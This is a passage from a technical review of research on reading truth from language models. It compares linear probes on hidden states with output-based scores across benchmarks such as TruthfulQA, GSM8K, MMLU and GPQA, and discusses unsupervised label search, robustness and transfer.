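For ordinary questions, the model's output is clearly a better readout of truth than a probe trained only on labels about misconceptions. In a separate run, limiting the probe to five PLS directions improved transfer by 0.10 to 0.14, presumably because the probe could learn fewer details specific to TruthfulQA.

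The TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on HaluEval. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a difference between misconceptions and the kind of errors models make when they invent text, but answer length may be a simpler explanation. Namjoo and colleagues found that in HaluEval's question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and their six features alone had an AUROC of 0.973. In TruthfulQA, any association between length and falsehood is weak and runs the other way. Even so, a probe that learned to rate longer, sentence-like answers as slightly more likely to be true could rank most of HaluEval backwards. The length difference also makes the near-perfect scores of probes trained on HaluEval weak evidence that they detect truth, since GPT-2's probe reached 0.977 there, hardly more than the six features.

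Performance recovered when Cho and colleagues trained one probe on several datasets jointly. As with the summed probes of Azizian and colleagues, this doesn't establish that the datasets share a truth direction. In a 2024 study of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test, leaving whole types of task out of the training data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions and 54% on other datasets. When they trained on more than 40 datasets instead, accuracy on the omitted types of task rose to about 70%. Adding datasets helped much more than adding examples from the same ones, and about ten examples from each were enough. Their probes used the outputs of individual attention heads, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cho and colleagues, but they suggest that some of the signal is general.

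All of these probes judged answers supplied by someone else. Cho and colleagues also had Qwen2-7B answer CommonsenseQA questions by choosing a letter, which they could mark exactly. Centroids had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own. One likely reason is that the model had already filtered out the options it scored as implausible, so the remaining wrong answers were ones it scored as plausible.

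## Checking maths solutions: output scores against unlabelled probes

A wrong maths solution often looks much like a right one, so errors can be hard to see at a glance. Canavan and colleagues compared output scores with unlabelled probes on the same solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, judge the solutions immediately, without working through the problem.

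### The competing readouts

The basic prompt gives the question and a solution, and ends with "I think this claim is". The output score is the log probability of "True" minus that of "False" at that point (some other tests use "Yes" and "No" instead). A few-shot prompt, unlike a zero-shot one, begins with examples whose labels can be correct, random or the model's own. Using the model's own labels is called bootstrapping. The model labels some solutions zero-shot, these labels go into a prompt for labelling more solutions, and the process repeats.

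For the probes, the researchers prepare contrast pairs as in contrast-consistent search and score each solution by w · (yᵢ − nᵢ), the difference between the two halves of its pair along a direction w. They can find w without labels, using contrast-consistent search or the top principal component, or take it from a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's labelled "larger than" statements. The last option is an example of easy-to-hard generalisation, the hope that a direction learned from questions people can label will work on questions they can't. A probe trained on correctly labelled GSM8K solutions gives an upper limit.

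This set-up slightly favours the unlabelled probes. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which contrast-consistent search did best on unmodified GSM8K, and they chose each unlabelled probe's sign to give the higher AUROC. Both choices depend on labels, and a zero-shot output score requires neither choice.

### Scores on unmodified solutions

Two studies used the same model and the same collection of solutions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels using only output probabilities. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) tested simpler alternatives, including few-shot prompts. The few-shot figures below come from the second study and the others from the first. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

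| Readout on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot output | 48% |
| Output, 4 examples with random labels | about 61% |
| Output, 16 examples with correct labels | about 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, best layer and sign | 67.0% |
| Output after fine-tuning on labels from the search | 77.0% |
| Output after fine-tuning on correct labels | 78.1% |

The unlabelled probe is 19 points more accurate than the zero-shot output, but the output matches it when the prompt contains 16 correct examples. Part of the 19-point gap comes from a flaw that Shrivastava and colleagues noticed in the prompt. It ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The zero-shot output may also rank correct solutions above incorrect ones better than its 48% accuracy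 suggests, as the smallest Qwen3 model's output did with logical conclusions.

The fine-tuned outputs score 10 or 11 points higher than the probe. As with GPT-2 XL on science questions, though, the fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states. A probe trained with labels on the original model would be a closer comparison. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, suggest that such probes can do well on the arithmetic itself. For three-digit additions, simple probes could recover the correct sum from the hidden states whether or not the model's answer was right, and error detectors trained with labels were over 90% accurate. Probes trained on simple arithmetic also worked on GSM8K problems that need only addition. Lower scores on GSM8K as a whole don't conflict with this, because a full solution can also go wrong in other ways, such as misreading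 the question.

### Searching for labels with output probabilities

Internal coherence maximisation looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. For a set D of labelled examples, the score to maximise is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples in D) − I(D)

where xᵢ is a question with a proposed solution and yᵢ its label. The model reads the other examples as a few-shot prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as calling two solutions true when they give different final answers. Without this term, labelling everything "True" would score well, because such labels are perfectly predictable. The weight α was usually 50.

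The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns it the most probable label given the rest, and repairs any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. The search can therefore escape a bad start early on, and later it rejects most changes that lower U. When Wen and colleagues started one search with every initial label wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

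The repair step is needed because U's penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at 50, raising one label's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 9 to U, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2, since the formula counts it once in each order. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions.

They then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. On GSM8K, this came within 1.1 points of fine-tuning on correct labels and beat fine-tuning on labels from the larger GPT-4o, which gave 75.1%. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for labels from human annotators. To check whether bad labels made little difference to fine-tuning or prompting, they randomly corrupted correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model's own. In many-shot prompts, the corrupted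 labels did substantially worse than the model's. The model's mistakes therefore seem to follow a pattern it can learn from, perhaps because they match its concept of a correct solution.

The result on TruthfulQA, 90.9% against 92.0% for correct labels, is less convincing. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule there relied on the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to share a label if their true labels matched. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to the question of which is the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government. Under this rule, a model that recognises one of them as wrong also labels the others correctly. The rule for GSM8K compares only final answers, so it doesn't leak the true labels.

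Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the search should fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, labelled that poem as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing. The labels followed an arbitrary preference, so the model could not infer them from the poems.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats label search, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways to make a model's behaviour more coherent, where coherence is the joint likelihood of its responses. A more coherent set of responses has a shorter description under the pretrained model. On this account, label search on GSM8K favours the labelling with the shortest description. Labelling the solutions by correctness may well give the shortest description, but the score doesn't guarantee this.

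### Simpler methods, and a version for probes

Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods recovered most of the benefit. They measured how much each method closed the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a prompt with many correct examples. Across the datasets, examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, presumably because they show the model the format and the kind of task. But on GSM8K, random labels stopped helping at about 61%.

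Bootstrapping went further. The researchers first collected zero-shot verdicts, put eight at a time into prompts to label new solutions, and then used up to 128 of the resulting labels in the final prompt. Each prompt contained equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples. On GSM8K, it took at least two rounds to get much improvement. When the researchers also removed contradictions between rounds, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap. With fine-tuning, the same combination closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

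Bootstrapping is also much faster. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas labelling 256 examples by coherence maximisation took hours with the 70B model on four H200 processors, because each step requires the model to predict every existing label again. Shrivastava and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original coherence maximisation method. In their run on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and a researcher without correct labels to check against would not know when to stop.

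The unsupervised methods come close to the accuracy of training on correct labels only when there are few labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points. The unsupervised methods all improved less, most did not improve at all, and some fell to 50–55%. The likely reason is that a large labelled dataset teaches the model something new, whereas the unsupervised methods can only use what it already represents.

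Fabien Roger, a co-author of both follow-up studies, found that the same idea works with probes. The method looks for consistent labels such that a linear probe trained on some of them predicts the rest. Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with contrast-consistent search on several datasets. The two did about equally well, and the new probe often came very close to one trained with correct labels. They suggest this is because both methods look for a direction that separates the items by a wide margin. If so, coherence maximisation's 10-point lead on GSM8K may come more from fine-tuning than from reading the output instead of the hidden states.

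### When the output follows the wrong feature

All these results come from favourable data, in which few other features compete with correctness. Canavan and colleagues added competing features to GSM8K one at a time. They now put both solutions in the prompt and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. In one version, they also wrote that a professor had given one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random. In another, they added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to one solution. In a third, they rewrote one solution in the past or future tense.

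The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues attribute the differences to salience, because the professor's view is easier for the methods to detect than punctuation or tense.

That explanation fits the unlabelled probes, because fitting each probe sets its direction. It needs some adjustment for the output scores, because the model's weights fix the direction of the logit difference. The professor's view must therefore have influenced the model's prediction. There is some reason to rely on a professor's view when the model can't check the solution at a glance, and a zero-shot prompt doesn't indicate that this professor is right only half the time.

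Accuracy can hide much of this influence. Suppose a method starts at 70% accuracy, its scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and correctness moves each score by 0.52 in the right direction. The professor moves it by k, helping half the time and hurting the other half. The accuracy is then

½ Φ(0.52 + k) + ½ Φ(0.52 − k)

A loss of 10 points requires a k of about 1.24, which would make the professor's effect 2.4 times as large as that of correctness. But a loss of only 2 points requires a k of about 0.48, which implies an effect nearly as large as that of correctness. Small losses from punctuation and tense are therefore weak evidence that a readout is unaffected by them. Measuring how often its classification changes when only the punctuation changes would be a more sensitive test.

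On LIAR, the dataset of political claims from the fact-checking website, the unlabelled probes followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy. So did the output scores, both with a zero-shot prompt and with bootstrapping, and the probe trained on number comparisons. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method followed it, as intended.

The one exception was a group of ensembles, which add up the scores of many principal components instead of using only the first. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the components. One uses no labels and flips any component that disagrees with the current majority. The other gives more weight to components that do well on labelled number comparisons. Under their formula, a component with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. On LIAR, the ensembles' verdicts matched factual accuracy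 better than they matched political leaning.

This success did not carry over to comments from news sites, where the model had to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit. Nearly every method, including the ensembles, tracked the comment's toxicity about as closely as its explicitness, or more closely. The exception here was bootstrapped prompting, an output method. Neither family of readouts was reliably safer, and a researcher without labels would not have known which exception to trust.

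### Training data that is nearly all right or all wrong

The unlabelled probes should also work less well when most training solutions have the same label, because subtracting the group averages then removes much of the difference between true and false.

For a probe whose direction is already fixed, this does no harm to the ranking. Written out in full, its score is

w · (hᵢ(true) − hᵢ(false)) − w · (m(true) − m(false))

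where the last term is the same for every solution, so it can't affect the AUROC. Imbalance can only do damage by leading the method to a worse direction. In the earlier worked example, the differences had an average of 2 for correct items and −2 for incorrect ones, with a noise variance of 0.5. If a share p of the training items is correct, the variance along the truth axis is

16 p (1 − p) + 0.5

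This is 4.5 if half the items are correct, 0.66 if 99% are, and 0.5 if all are. As the data becomes less balanced, truth becomes much less salient, so principal component analysis is more likely to choose another direction.

When all the GSM8K training solutions were correct, contrast-consistent search and the top principal component did much worse. But when all were incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The model may represent some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, since they can range from a small slip to nonsense. Subtracting an average leaves these differences in place, so a probe could still learn a direction from them. Correct solutions may vary less. If this explanation is right, training on incorrect solutions that the model's output rates as about equally implausible should remove the advantage.

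A probe trained with labels can make use of a lopsided dataset. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each. Without labels, there is no way to tell that the dataset is lopsided. Canavan and colleagues suggest using zero-shot verdicts to pick a roughly balanced training set, but those verdicts may follow the wrong feature too.

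### Claims with no factual answer

A good readout should also give an uncertain score when a question has no factual answer or the model can't work it out. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the larger Llama 3.1 70B by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

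They measured relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the maths scores, P is the scores of political opinions, and μ is the average of each. Suppose correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones −1. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 1, the ideal value. If half the opinions score 1 and half −1, relative confidence is 0.5, because the opinions' scores are as extreme as the maths scores. If every opinion scores −3, it falls to 0.18, because the readout mainly separates the two subjects.

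Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even if the two averages were equal, a value below 60% would mean that the opinions' scores had more than 82% of the spread of the maths scores. A threshold on confidence would therefore let through many opinions along with the maths verdicts.

The readouts failed in different ways. Some unlabelled methods, including contrast-consistent search, learned to tell maths from politics, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in their blog post on the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. This is partly an artefact of the test, since real datasets seldom combine two such different subjects.

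Bootstrapped prompting kept a good AUROC on the maths but ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct. The procedure probably encourages this, because every example in its prompts must be labelled either "True" or "False". If the first round's labels slightly favour liberal opinions, the model can continue that pattern and apply it more consistently in later rounds. Coherence maximisation might do the same, since a consistent political labelling is also highly predictable, but Canavan and colleagues didn't test it.

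A supervised probe did much better when trained with a target of 0.5 for opinions, so the hidden states contain enough information to distinguish opinions from maths solutions. The matching upper limit for the output used a prompt with correctly labelled examples, including opinions labelled "indeterminate". Both methods require someone to identify the questions that have no definite answer, which is harder when a question has an answer beyond the model's ability.

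## Harder tasks and unfamiliar statements: how the internal signal weakens

School maths solutions differ from statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in length, subject and style as well as difficulty, so a weak signal on them could have several causes. Poulis and colleagues changed fewer of these at once by building six tasks from the same kind of facts about cities, with later tasks needing more steps but no new kind of knowledge. They built three more tasks from arithmetic.

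### A ladder of tasks

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state at the end of each statement and tested it on new statements from the same task. The last column gives the share of the hidden states' variance at layer 25 that lies along the probe's direction.

| Task | What it requires | Example | Share of variance |
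|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | one fact and "not" | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | two facts and "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: (five cities) | 1.1% |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) | 1.1% |
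| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For F4, F5 and arithmetic, probes could not read truth until much later layers. A model can solve F3 by checking both cities, as in F2, even though F3 looks like a counting task. This may be why its results resemble those for the simple facts.

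A probe can also be accurate on its own task before the model has a general truth direction. The F0 probe was nearly perfect from layer 4, several layers before it stopped reversing on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their two-direction picture may describe a stage in the model's processing more than its final result.

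### Where transfer breaks and where information runs out

At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. Both probes use the same hidden states, so the F3 probe's direction must miss a signal that the F4 probe's direction picks up. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold would classify about 55% of F4 statements correctly with the F3 probe and 74% with the F4 probe.

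But F4's own probe also scores well below the near-perfect result of the F3 probe on F3, and a change of direction can't explain the gap. To find where the drop begins, the researchers tested lists of intermediate length. Performance fell as soon as the list had three cities and hardly fell further with four or five, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

Some of the information may be missing at that point in the text, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe may also have needed more labels. It had 1,400 training statements for 4,096 coordinates, and 43% of the variance lay along a single direction unrelated to the probe's direction. The same number of labels was enough for F3, where truth was more salient. The score of 0.82 is therefore a lower limit on what the hidden states contain.

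It is also unclear what the F4 probe learned. If a list has one German city and the statement claims four, a rough estimate is enough to reject the claim, but if the statement claims two, the model has to count. The probe could score well above chance by detecting rough mismatches, even if the model never computes an exact count. Sorting the probe's errors by how far the claimed number is from the true one would test this.

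In arithmetic, the A1 probe did well on its own task but much worse on A2 and even worse on A3. The A2 probe stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on A3. Even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. With 300 test items, chance typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.03, so there is probably some signal, but very little. This is the clearest case in which the hidden states themselves contain little information about whether a statement is true. A partial calculation would have been enough for many items, because the false answers differ from the right ones by at most 10. Unless division is involved, checking only the last digit would catch about nine false answers in ten, so success on A1 doesn't show that the model worked out the whole sum.

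A1 and F4 also show two reasons why true and false statements may not form visible clusters. The truth direction accounts for only about 1% of the variance in each, so a principal component plot would probably miss it in both. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the probe's direction, the true and false A1 equations separated visibly, while the F4 statements were almost indistinguishable. A1 therefore has a clear signal with low salience. In F4, the classes overlap even along the best direction found, where an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to averages only about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

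Scores as low as 0.57 need to be compared with those of a classifier that uses only a statement's words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained such classifiers, and they scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets it examined. But one trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the published probe on LLaMA-2-13B was right on only 7% of them. Surface wording could therefore explain the probe's reversal. The same baseline would be useful for the counting tasks, where statements get longer as the tasks get harder.

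Poulis and colleagues did not measure the model's outputs. If the logits separated F4 statements with an AUROC well above 0.82, the problem would be the probe. If the logits' AUROC were also about 0.82, the model itself would probably be uncertain.

### What asking the model changes

The logit readout requires a question, but the probes above used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new truth directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones. For counting and arithmetic, the old and new directions were more alike in the last layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

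The shift in direction depended partly on the final cue, "Answer:". When the researchers kept the question but removed the cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation was not responsible. Prompts that had the cue but opened with an irrelevant sentence also moved the direction, though less, and they didn't change how probes transferred between tasks the way a real question did. The model may form a separate judgement when it has to answer.

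Adding a question helped some probes generalize. Without a question, the A1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, and the A2 probe transferred poorly. With a question, the A1 and A2 probes reached 1.00 and 0.96, respectively. In the two Gemma models, the clearer improvement was in transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts.

However, transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low under every prompt. In some tasks, adding a question meant that truth became readable later or that the best score fell. A question can apparently make the directions for easy tasks more similar, but it doesn't make the model carry out a calculation it otherwise fails to do. Probes trained on bare F3 to F5 statements also lost much of their accuracy on prompts with a question.

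### The same statement in unfamiliar words

Unusual wording can also make a statement harder to judge. Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, "Yoda" word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish, then applied P(True), a linear probe and a non-linear probe to them. They trained new probes for each altered dataset, so a low score can't be explained by a probe having seen only the original wording.

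They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. The researchers then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means a faster decline:

| Dataset | 8B, linear probe | 8B, P(True) | 70B, linear probe | 70B, P(True) |
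|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true-or-false statements | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.36 |
| MMLU (school to professional subjects) | −1.89 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

All the readouts get worse, and neither family of readouts is generally more robust. For Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) declines faster on simple statements and TruthfulQA, but both differences are only about 1.5 times their combined standard error, so chance could explain them. For the 70B model, the linear and non-linear probes both decline faster than P(True) on all four datasets.

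The 70B result is surprising because the probes had the advantage of new labels for each altered dataset. The choice of layers may partly explain it. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, as well as the eighth layer from the end and the last layer. The model has 80 layers, so the untested stretch after layer 28 covers more than half the network. It includes layer 33, where *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the best separation for this model.

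The slopes are less reliable for comparing models. A larger model usually assigns lower perplexity to the same text, so the same loss of AUROC can occur over a smaller range of perplexity and give a steeper slope. If a readout starts near chance, its AUROC can't fall much further, which is why Haller and colleagues excluded the 1B model from their comparison of sizes. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, which may mean that it never worked.

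Perplexity doesn't capture every kind of difficulty either. Translation lowered the 8B model's scores without measurably raising perplexity, although translation software errors could account for some of the drop. Negation hardly affected the probes but noticeably lowered P(True). The probes could learn a new direction from negated training statements, while the weights that produce P(True) were fixed.

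A probe that isn't retrained can perform much worse on a changed prompt, even one without typos. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt to the bare question and options lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by an average of 11.1 points across six trivia datasets.

### Separation and accuracy across subjects

For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, Haller and colleagues also report how well the non-linear probe separated right from wrong answers and how accurately the 8B model chose between four options. The two measures have a correlation of 0.82 across subjects, so the probe tends to do badly in the subjects where the model does badly.

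To compare them directly, suppose that the probe's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. An AUROC of A then puts the averages d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart. Choosing the highest-scoring of four options would succeed with probability

∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)³ dx

where φ is the normal density. The formula gives the chance that the right answer scores above three independent wrong ones.

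| Subject | Probe AUROC | Equivalent accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 0.61 | 36% | 34% |
| College physics | 0.72 | 50% | 43% |
| Anatomy | 0.84 | 67% | 68% |
| Marketing | 0.91 | 80% | 90% |
| International law | 0.68 | 44% | 81% |

In abstract algebra, both readouts are only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The simplest explanation for the probe's weak separation of the answers is that the model hasn't learned most of them. This doesn't explain the probe's poor separation in international law, where the model usually picks the right option.

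Across all subjects, the average AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%, while the model's average accuracy is 68%. This gap doesn't show that the hidden states contain less information than the output, because the multiple-choice test gives the model all four options at once, while the probe gets one answer at a time. Many subjects also have fewer than 200 questions, which is little data for training a probe. Converting AUROC to accuracy also assumes that scores are comparable across questions, so the 52% may understate how well a probe ranks the options within one question.

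Haller and colleagues tested whether the signal was more robust when the model knew the answer. They kept only the MMLU questions that the 8B model had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell about as fast when the wording became less familiar. So a model can answer the original question correctly and still have a fragile signal.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

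If labels for hard questions are scarce, a researcher might train a readout on easy ones and hope that it transfers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama-2-70B, now an old model. They used solved examples in the prompt, linear probes and fine-tuning, and measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

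share recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

Suppose a model's accuracy on hard questions is 40% with zero-shot prompting, 46% after training on easy data and 48% after training on hard data. Easy data then gives 6 of the 8 points gained with hard data, a share of 75%.

The share was usually between 70% and 100%, whether difficulty was measured by school grade, number of reasoning steps or something else. This was broadly true of both linear probes and prompting, so the result doesn't show that hidden states are the better place to look. The share was lower when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science and maths questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74%, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

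Easy questions can even be the better choice for training a probe, because hard ones cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Linear probes trained on easy questions did better on college-level questions than probes trained on hard ones once at least 10% of the easy questions, and so 20% of the hard ones, were mislabelled.

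These results seem to conflict with the failure between F3 and F4, but the two studies measured different things. A high recovered share means that easy data helped nearly as much as hard data, even though accuracy on the hard questions could still be low. The probes behind these results also only had to rank the options for one question, so an offset shared by all four options would not change the ranking. A college question may be hard for people but require the model to recall only one more fact, whereas F4 changes the operation the model has to carry out.

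The evidence from newer models is mixed. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU answers with Llama-3.1-8B. These probes generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer many MMLU questions. For those questions, the correctness labels are unrelated to how the model represents truth, so they add noise to the probe's training data. Simple statements provide less evidence about the truth direction, but with less noise.

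Bao and colleagues also found that probes transferred better in more capable models. Probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but worked in four for Llama-3.1-8B and in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only had to beat chance.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic true-or-false datasets from answers that language models had generated. They found that transfer to these datasets remained difficult in the two open models they tested.

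### Statements the model can't judge

So far, every statement has been true or false, even if the model couldn't tell which. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters using statements about invented places (such as "Staakess"), medicines and words, which a model can't know to be true or false. Binary probes confidently labelled many of these statements true or false, even when they could abstain. Linear probes trained with a third class, "neither", did substantially better. The hidden states therefore differ for these statements, but a probe has to be trained to detect the difference.

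Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and concluded that models don't represent truth on a single axis. But adding a third class, for statements that are neither, can produce this result by itself. Suppose the average hidden states of the three classes form an equilateral triangle. The direction from the other two classes to "true" then has a cosine of −0.5 with the matching direction to "false", rather than the −1 of exact opposites, even though true and false statements still differ along one straight line.

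In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with fictional ones, such as claims about Gotham City, that had probably appeared in the models' training data. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one kind of statement into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its classifications changed.

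| Statements moved into the "true" class | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |

The distances between the groups may explain this. On a measure of how far apart two sets of hidden states lie, true and false city statements were 0.40 apart, true and invented ones 0.58, and true and fictional ones 2.28. Invented statements lie close to the boundary between true and false, so relabelling them shifts the boundary and changes how a probe classifies some real facts. Fictional statements form a separate group, so a probe can reclassify them with little effect on the rest.

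The size of the groups may exaggerate the figure for word definitions, because invented statements made up nearly 60% of the enlarged "true" class there. But fictional statements made up half of the class when they were added instead, and they changed far fewer verdicts. The hidden states never changed in this experiment, so it measures how well they separate the kinds of statement and doesn't show a model changing its judgement.

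When a model doesn't know the answer to a hard question, a probe's score need not be neutral. Statements about things the model has never encountered can have hidden states close to those of true and false statements, and a binary probe will then give them confident scores unrelated to truth. A researcher who pools them with known statements will see a weak separation between true and false. Statements about invented names are only a stand-in for hard questions, because a model may recognise every term in a question about quantum chemistry and still be unable to work out the answer.

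### What expert-level questions could settle

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a natural benchmark for comparing the two readouts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even after more than half an hour with web access. The Diamond subset has 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

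A brief search found no study that takes both readouts from a recent model on the same GPQA items. The nearest comparison is on programming tasks, in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026). A probe on Qwen2.5-Coder's hidden states predicted whether an attempt was correct with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the attempt's log probability. For DiffuCoder, which generates text by diffusion, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, and the best score computed from the output had 0.838. The output was about as informative as the hidden states for both models.

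A direct test on GPQA could show a model each question with one option at a time, ask whether the option is correct, and take the logit difference and a labelled probe's score from the same final state. The five explanations of weak separation predict different results:

| Explanation | Logit difference | Labelled probes | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | AUROC near 0.5 | near 0.5 at every layer | both improve on questions the model reliably answers without options |
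| Truth has low salience | well above 0.5 | good on the same state, given enough labels | clustering still fails on that state |
| Wrong layer or token | well above 0.5 | good at the final state, poor where the weak plot came from | scores vary sharply by position |
| Several truth directions | may be well above 0.5 | weak when subjects are pooled | good within physics or biology, poor between them |
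| The judgement forms only when asked | well above 0.5 | good with the question, poor without it | new training doesn't rescue the unasked probe |

If one threshold on the logit difference works for all three subjects, the normalised final state must contain a direction that they share. Separate directions for each subject could then explain a weak reading at earlier layers, but not in that state.

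GPQA's Diamond subset is too small to reliably detect a small gap between the readouts. With 198 correct and 594 wrong options, chance typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.024. The subset is also too small to train a probe with thousands of weights. The probe could be trained on easier science questions instead, but it might then learn the wrong direction. Testing the same probe on easy and hard questions from each subject would help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

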